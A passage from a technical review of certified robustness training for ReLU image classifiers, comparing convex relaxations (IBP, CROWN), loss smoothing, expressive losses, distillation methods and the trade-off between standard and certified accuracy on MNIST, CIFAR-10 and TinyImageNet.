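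$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \xi)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

This method adds noise to the weights, and only during training, whereas randomised smoothing adds noise to the input. Balauca and colleagues prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable for any loss that doesn't grow too fast.

Whether averaging improves the final bound depends on $\sigma$. In the example where gradient ascent crossed the jump and ended with a bound of 0.5, averaging with $\sigma = 0.1$ turns the jump into a steep slope. Ascent in small steps from $w = -0.2$ then stops near $-0.13$, where CROWN's bound is 0.83. Averaging with $\sigma = 0.5$ smooths the jump so much that ascent continues past it to $w \approx 0.25$, where the bound is 0.37.

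Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) draws random changes $\xi_i$, evaluates the loss on both sides of the current weights, and adds up the results:

$$\text{gradient} \ \propto\ \sum_i \xi_i \big(L(\theta + \xi_i) - L(\theta - \xi_i)\big).$$

Suppose $w = -0.05$ and $\xi = 0.1$ in the example. The bound is about 0.10 at $w = 0.05$ and about 0.81 at $w = -0.15$, so the estimate correctly points left, away from the jump. PGPE uses only loss values, so it also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient.

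RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at the perturbed weights. At the same two points the gradients are 1.8 and 1.6, so the estimate points to the right, across the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the gradient of the averaged loss when the original loss is discontinuous. PGPE is therefore the better test of the explanation, although RGS is much faster.

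The PGPE experiments used small networks with about 5,000 to 7,000 weights and certified all of them with the same complete verifier. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Test | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
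| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

IBP wins all four comparisons with ordinary training, and CROWN wins all four with PGPE. This supports the explanation, but part of the reversal comes from IBP doing worse with PGPE. At the two larger radii, CROWN with PGPE still does worse than IBP with ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ it also does worse than CROWN with ordinary training. The starting points also differed, since only the PGPE runs began from adversarially trained networks.

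On an even smaller network, PGPE reached 85.15% with α-CROWN and 85.00% with CROWN. The extra tightness helped very little there, though α-CROWN used only one step of slope optimisation.

RGS made it possible to use larger networks. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. CROWN alone therefore gained 7.80 points over IBP, and smoothing added 1.75. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the corresponding accuracies were 95.82%, 95.95% and 97.15%, so smoothing accounted for most of the gain.

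At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, CROWN with RGS reached 25.25% and IBP reached 29.12%. CROWN with RGS reached 29.25% when training started from the IBP-trained weights. Training with the tighter relaxation could thus slightly improve the IBP-trained weights, but did not produce equally good ones without that start. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, and that networks then need the stronger constraint IBP puts on their weights. They say it is unknown whether the problems they smoothed away fully explain the paradox.

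Tighter relaxations also take much more compute. Training the five-layer MNIST network with IBP took ten minutes on one GPU. CROWN with RGS took about one GPU-hour for each of 70 passes through the data, roughly 400 times as much in total, and the researchers estimate that PGPE would take 40 GPU-hours per pass. CROWN itself is the main reason for the increase, since RGS only doubles the compute it needs. The researchers did not have enough compute to use CROWN on the seven-layer networks that give the best published results.

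Leading methods still rely on IBP, usually combined with adversarial attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) builds on this combination. It cites Jovanović and colleagues' explanation for why tighter relaxations do worse, but does not retest it. It also cites a finding that IBP-based training, unlike other training, tightens a network's IBP bounds. That fits the cross-checks in which IBP certified almost nothing on networks trained with CROWN or DeepZ.

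### Which functions a relaxation can analyse exactly

A relaxation could also hinder training by ruling out useful functions altogether. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which piecewise linear functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network that a relaxation analyses exactly, meaning that it returns the true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

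For functions of a single input, the answer depends on the relaxation:

| Relaxation | Functions of one input with an exactly analysable network |
|---|---|
| IBP | All monotone functions, but not all convex ones |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | At least all monotone and all convex functions |
| Triangle | At least all monotone and all convex functions |
| Multi-neuron, all neurons of a layer jointly | All piecewise linear functions |

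A network can build an increasing function from small ramps that all reach their minimum at the left end of the interval and their maximum at the right end, so IBP gets the exact range by adding up the ramps' separate bounds. For $|x|$, written as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, the true maximum is 1, but IBP adds the two separate maxima and gets 2. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no ReLU network for $|x|$ avoids this problem on every interval.

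CROWN with slope 0 analyses that same network exactly, because the two upper lines, $(x + 1)/2$ and $(1 - x)/2$, add up to 1. But $|x|$ can also be written as the network $-x + 2\max(0, x)$, for which CROWN with slope 0 gives a lower bound of $-1$ instead of 0. A convex function with $k$ corners has $2^k$ such one-layer networks, since each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation analyses all of them exactly, while CROWN with slope 0 is exact only when every ReLU opens in the right direction. Baader and colleagues suggest that there are therefore more good weights to find when training with a tighter relaxation, provided the optimisation problem can be solved.

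With two inputs, even a function as simple as $\max(x, y)$ has no finite ReLU network that the triangle can analyse exactly. Baader and colleagues prove this for every single-neuron relaxation. Close enough to a suitable point on the line $x = y$, every ReLU in the network either switches on that line or doesn't switch at all. They show that such a network can be reduced, without loosening its bounds, to $y + \max(0, x - y)$, which has a single neuron. The triangle does not bound this form exactly, as the earlier example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$ showed.

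The proof depends on requiring exact bounds on every box. The extra ReLU that repaired the bound in that example works only for one fixed region. A cap at 1 corrects the bound on the square $[0, 1]^2$ but has no effect on the smaller square $[0.4, 0.6]^2$, where the triangle's upper bound is 0.7 and the true maximum is 0.6.

Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that allows a small error. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error $\epsilon > 0$, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within $\epsilon$ of the function's true range on every box. That network may be far larger than anyone could train, and the proof doesn't show whether gradient descent would find its weights.

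## Whether certified robustness costs standard accuracy

The choice of certifier does not affect a finished network's standard accuracy, but training a network to be easy to certify usually lowers it. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture for $\varepsilon = 8/255$, one on adversarial examples and one with a certified training loss. The adversarially trained network classified 78.16% of the unperturbed test images correctly, and the certifiably trained network classified 55.13% correctly. But on a sample of 500 images, branch and bound proved the certifiably trained network robust on 35.8% and the adversarially trained network robust on none.

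### How loose bounds shrink a network's response

Loose bounds in a certified training loss can penalise harmless weights, so training shrinks them. This is called over-regularisation. Regularisation is any pressure during training that keeps a network's function simple.

Suppose the input is a single number $x$, with class A at $x = 1$, class B at $x = -1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Two hidden neurons compute $z_1 = \max(0, 2x + 4)$ and $z_2 = \max(0, x + 4)$. Both are always active on these inputs, so $z_1 - z_2 = x$. Let the score of class A minus the score of class B be

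$$w(z_1 - z_2) = wx.$$

Any positive $w$ classifies both inputs correctly under every perturbation, and the smallest true margin is $0.5w$.

IBP treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same $x$. For the input at $x = 1$, it combines the lowest $z_1$, which is 5, with the highest $z_2$, which is 5.5, and gets a bound of $-0.5w$. The bound for the other input is the same. The training loss is then $\log(1 + e^{0.5w})$, which grows with $w$, so training shrinks $w$ to zero. At $w = 0$, the network gives both classes the same score on every input and has lost all its standard accuracy, although nothing was wrong with the original weights. CROWN's bound is exact here because no neuron is unstable, so training with it would increase $w$.

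Training could also make the IBP bound tighter by changing the hidden weights. If $z_2$ stayed at 4 for every input, the difference would be $2x$ and IBP would be exact. But a deep network has many such dependencies, and a function that avoids them all may fit the data worse.

### Losses between an attack and a bound

Newer training methods reduce over-regularisation by mixing the IBP bound with the result of an attack. Let $m_{\text{adv}}$ be the lowest margin the attack finds and $L$ the IBP bound, so that $L \le m^* \le m_{\text{adv}}$. With one rival class, the loss for a margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a loss expressive if it rises continuously from $\ell(m_{\text{adv}})$ to $\ell(L)$ as a coefficient $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Two of their examples are

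$$\text{CC-IBP: } \ \ell\big((1 - \alpha)\,m_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L\big), \qquad \text{MTL-IBP: } \ (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(m_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\ell(L).$$

Both are ordinary adversarial training at $\alpha = 0$ and IBP training at $\alpha = 1$. Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that even complete certifiers can rarely handle in a reasonable time. Between these two values, a smaller $\alpha$ generally gives higher standard accuracy but makes the network harder to certify.

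In the two-neuron example, the attack finds the true minimum, $0.5w$, so CC-IBP computes its loss from a margin of $(0.5 - \alpha)w$. Training increases $w$ if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and shrinks it to zero if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. MTL-IBP with $\alpha$ below 0.5 settles at

$$w = 2\log\frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha},$$

which is about 4.4 for $\alpha = 0.1$. IBP cannot certify the resulting network, since its bound is $-2.2$, but CROWN's bound is 2.2 and certifies both inputs.

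The best $\alpha$ therefore depends on the certifier. De Palma and colleagues note that less precise certifiers need a larger $\alpha$, so a tighter certifier can improve standard accuracy indirectly by allowing training with a smaller $\alpha$. Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in a related loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small colour photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.0005, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

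These losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. In the earlier four-input example, the input with $b = 0.4$ has a true minimum margin of $-0.1$, an IBP bound of $-0.6$ and a lowest attacked margin of 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, CC-IBP uses a margin of

$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times (-0.6) = 0.3,$$

as if the input were robust. Only an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more would bring this figure down to the true minimum. Melis and colleagues call such losses unsound for this reason, but the final certificates remain sound. The loss only helps choose the weights. After training, a sound certifier computes a fresh bound for the finished network, and for this input the bound could not exceed $-0.1$.

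SABR, an earlier method, applies IBP to a smaller box around the point the attack finds. The box's size plays the role of $\alpha$, and the resulting loss can also fall below the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues report that for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, approximating the worst-case loss more closely did not necessarily improve the combination of standard and certified accuracy.

### Certified training against adversarial training

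De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four certified training methods: IBP, a faster variant called Fast-IBP, CROWN-IBP, and a method that uses the DeepZ relaxation. They tested every network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table shows their $\ell_\infty$ results, converted from errors to accuracies. For each radius, it lists the certified training method with the highest attack accuracy.

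| Test | Attack accuracy, adversarial training | Attack accuracy, best certified training | Method | Standard accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 97.9% | 98.3% | Fast-IBP | 0.1 |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 90.5% | 94.2% | Fast-IBP | 0.7 |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 67.9% | 89.6% | Fast-IBP | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 62.2% | 57.3% | DeepZ | about 17 |
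| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | 49.4% | 41.5% | Fast-IBP | about 26 |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 30.2% | 32.7% | CROWN-IBP | about 30 |

On MNIST, certified training gave higher attack accuracy than adversarial training but slightly lower standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gave lower standard accuracy at every radius and lower attack accuracy at the two smaller radii. On TinyImageNet, it was up to 35 points lower in standard accuracy and up to 20 points lower in attack accuracy. The adversarially trained networks may be less robust than their attack accuracy suggests, but the difference in standard accuracy doesn't depend on any attack.

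The loss of standard accuracy also depended on the relaxation. For $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was about 60% with DeepZ training, about 38% with IBP and about 16% with Fast-IBP, compared with about 85% with adversarial training. Tighter relaxations therefore reduced standard accuracy less here, but at large $\ell_\infty$ radii they are usually too hard to optimise.

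De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that unstable neurons cause much of the drop in standard accuracy. Each unstable neuron enlarges the relaxed set. If that set crosses the boundary between two classes, the loss penalises the network for outputs that no allowed input produces. The number of unstable neurons rose as the perturbation radius grew and as the classes got closer together. This is only a correlation, since nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed.

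### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

Because $\alpha$ and other training settings trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, a single network's results are weak evidence of how good a training method is. If method 1 reaches 80% standard and 63% certified accuracy and method 2 reaches 78% and 64%, neither is clearly better. A fairer comparison uses each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which no other setting of that method does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

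Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for these fronts automatically. For each method and test, they tried 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, training radius and mixing coefficients, on the same seven-layer network. They used fast certifiers during the search and, for the final results, αβ-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares previously published results with points chosen from the new fronts. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

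| Test | Method | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $2/255$ | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 |
| CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
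| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 |
| TinyImageNet, $1/255$ | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 34.24 / 20.79 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 32.38 / 20.71 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 39.80 / 30.45 |

In the published results, MTL-IBP beats IBP on both standard and certified accuracy in all three tests. After retuning, this is no longer true on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, where all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest there when standard accuracy matters more, and SABR and MTL-IBP are strongest when certified accuracy matters more. In the other two tests, only SABR and MTL-IBP reach the combined front. SABR generally has higher standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy.

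Much of the improvement for IBP came from giving more weight to the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, a step that later work had dropped. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, putting more weight on the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds improved certified accuracy at a radius of $2/255$, but at $8/255$ that weight had to be close to zero. This fits the earlier evidence that tight relaxations become harder to train with as the radius grows.

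Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's practice of tuning on the test set, which inflates the results. When they tuned on separate validation images, the CIFAR-10 fronts were almost always worse. They also ran each setting only once during the search, and repeated runs varied by up to about half a point, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

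In distillation, a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. Two methods from 2026 use a student with the same architecture as its adversarially trained teacher, which has high standard accuracy but is almost impossible to certify.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. The penalty is the squared distance between the student's last-hidden-layer values and the teacher's for the unperturbed image. The student's term in this distance combines its values on the attacked image with IBP bounds on those values, using the same $\alpha$ as CC-IBP.

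AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes only the attack term of MTL-IBP. It trains the student's class probabilities on the attacked image to match the teacher's probabilities on the unperturbed image. An ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target margin. If the teacher gives 90% to the correct class and 10% to its only rival, the target margin is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

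The table again gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs.

| Test | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $2/255$ | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, $1/255$ | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

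CC-Dist improved both standard and certified accuracy in every test, although its gain in certified accuracy at $8/255$ is within the variation between runs. The gains show that CC-IBP alone had not reached this architecture's limit. In each row, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy and the lowest standard accuracy.

Melis and colleagues also ran both distillation methods with the same teacher and settings. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.80%. CC-Dist did much better in De Palma's experiments, so part of this gap probably comes from the teacher or settings chosen for AD-CERT.

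Careful tuning can achieve as much as distillation. On TinyImageNet, the retuned SABR network has higher standard and certified accuracy than AD-CERT, and the retuned MTL-IBP network has higher certified accuracy than either distillation method. Kaulen and colleagues did not tune any distillation methods, so their study does not show how much tuning and distillation would improve accuracy together.

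### What a true trade-off would look like

Some data force a trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness. Suppose an attacker can move a feature $x$ by up to 0.3 but cannot change a second feature $b$. Class A always has $x = 0$ and class B always has $x = 0.2$, while $b$ indicates the correct class 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x$ can reach 100% standard accuracy, but its exact robust accuracy is then zero because an attacker can turn either value of $x$ into the other. A classifier that uses only $b$ has 90% standard accuracy and 90% robust accuracy. Any classifier with 100% standard accuracy on these data has zero robust accuracy, so the trade-off would remain even with an exact certifier and a perfect optimiser.

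With $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, the conflict disappears, because a threshold at $x = 0.1$ classifies every perturbed input correctly. More generally, two inputs from different classes cannot both be robust if some point lies within $\varepsilon$ of each. If all inputs from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest input is correct everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of each input. For a finite set of such inputs, the approximation result for IBP that Baader and colleagues cite implies that some ReLU network classifies them all correctly and can be certified by IBP on all of them. Any loss of accuracy on those inputs must come from the network's size or from training. A network that IBP certifies on all of those inputs might still do badly on new ones.

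De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested a case of this kind. They placed two classes on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with radii 20 apart, and allowed perturbations of length at most 5 along a few random directions. A classifier that checks whether an input is closer to the inner or the outer sphere withstands all of these, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict on this data. Yet training with the DeepZ-based method gave standard accuracy up to 25 points lower, and robust accuracy up to 45 points lower, than adversarial training of the same small network. Weak attacks cannot explain the gap, because the researchers could search each allowed direction thoroughly.

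The best possible classifier for real images is unknown, so researchers have to test whether the front between standard and certified accuracy moves when they improve the certifier, the training method or the architecture. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ and on TinyImageNet, retuning and distillation both moved it outward, so the older fronts were not limits set by the data.

At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy has stayed near 35% for every ReLU method in the tables. A better certifier could add little, because the average attack accuracy of the CC-IBP networks was 36.06%, only 1.17 points above their certified accuracy. SortNet, a different architecture whose design prevents its outputs from changing by more than its inputs do, reached 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy, according to figures that Melis and colleagues collected. AD-CERT is lower on both measures. Both accuracies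 can therefore be higher on this dataset than these ReLU networks achieve, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

The adversarially trained teachers may be further evidence that the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy can improve. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ had 88.23% standard accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under attack, against 81.55% and 70.71% for its student. If the attack results are close to the true robust accuracy, the teacher is better on both measures, and an exact certifier fast enough to finish would confirm this without retraining. So far, branch and bound has certified only 1.2% of a sample of 500 images for the teacher, so its robust accuracy remains uncertain.

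But standard accuracy also falls under adversarial training, which uses no relaxation. In De Bartolomeis and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it dropped from about 83% to 76% as the training radius rose from $2/255$ to $8/255$. Loose bounds cannot explain that drop. It may come from the data, but De Bartolomeis and colleagues also cite a proof that adversarial training can lower standard accuracy when there are too few training examples, even if the labels contain no noise and no perturbation changes the true class.

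The front is most likely to be near its limit on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. After retuning, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reached certified accuracies between 93% and 94%, with standard accuracies between 98.5% and 98.8%, and SortNet did no better. Even there, the loss in standard accuracy is small. The AD-CERT student classified 98.85% of the unperturbed images correctly, compared with 99.43% for its adversarially trained teacher.
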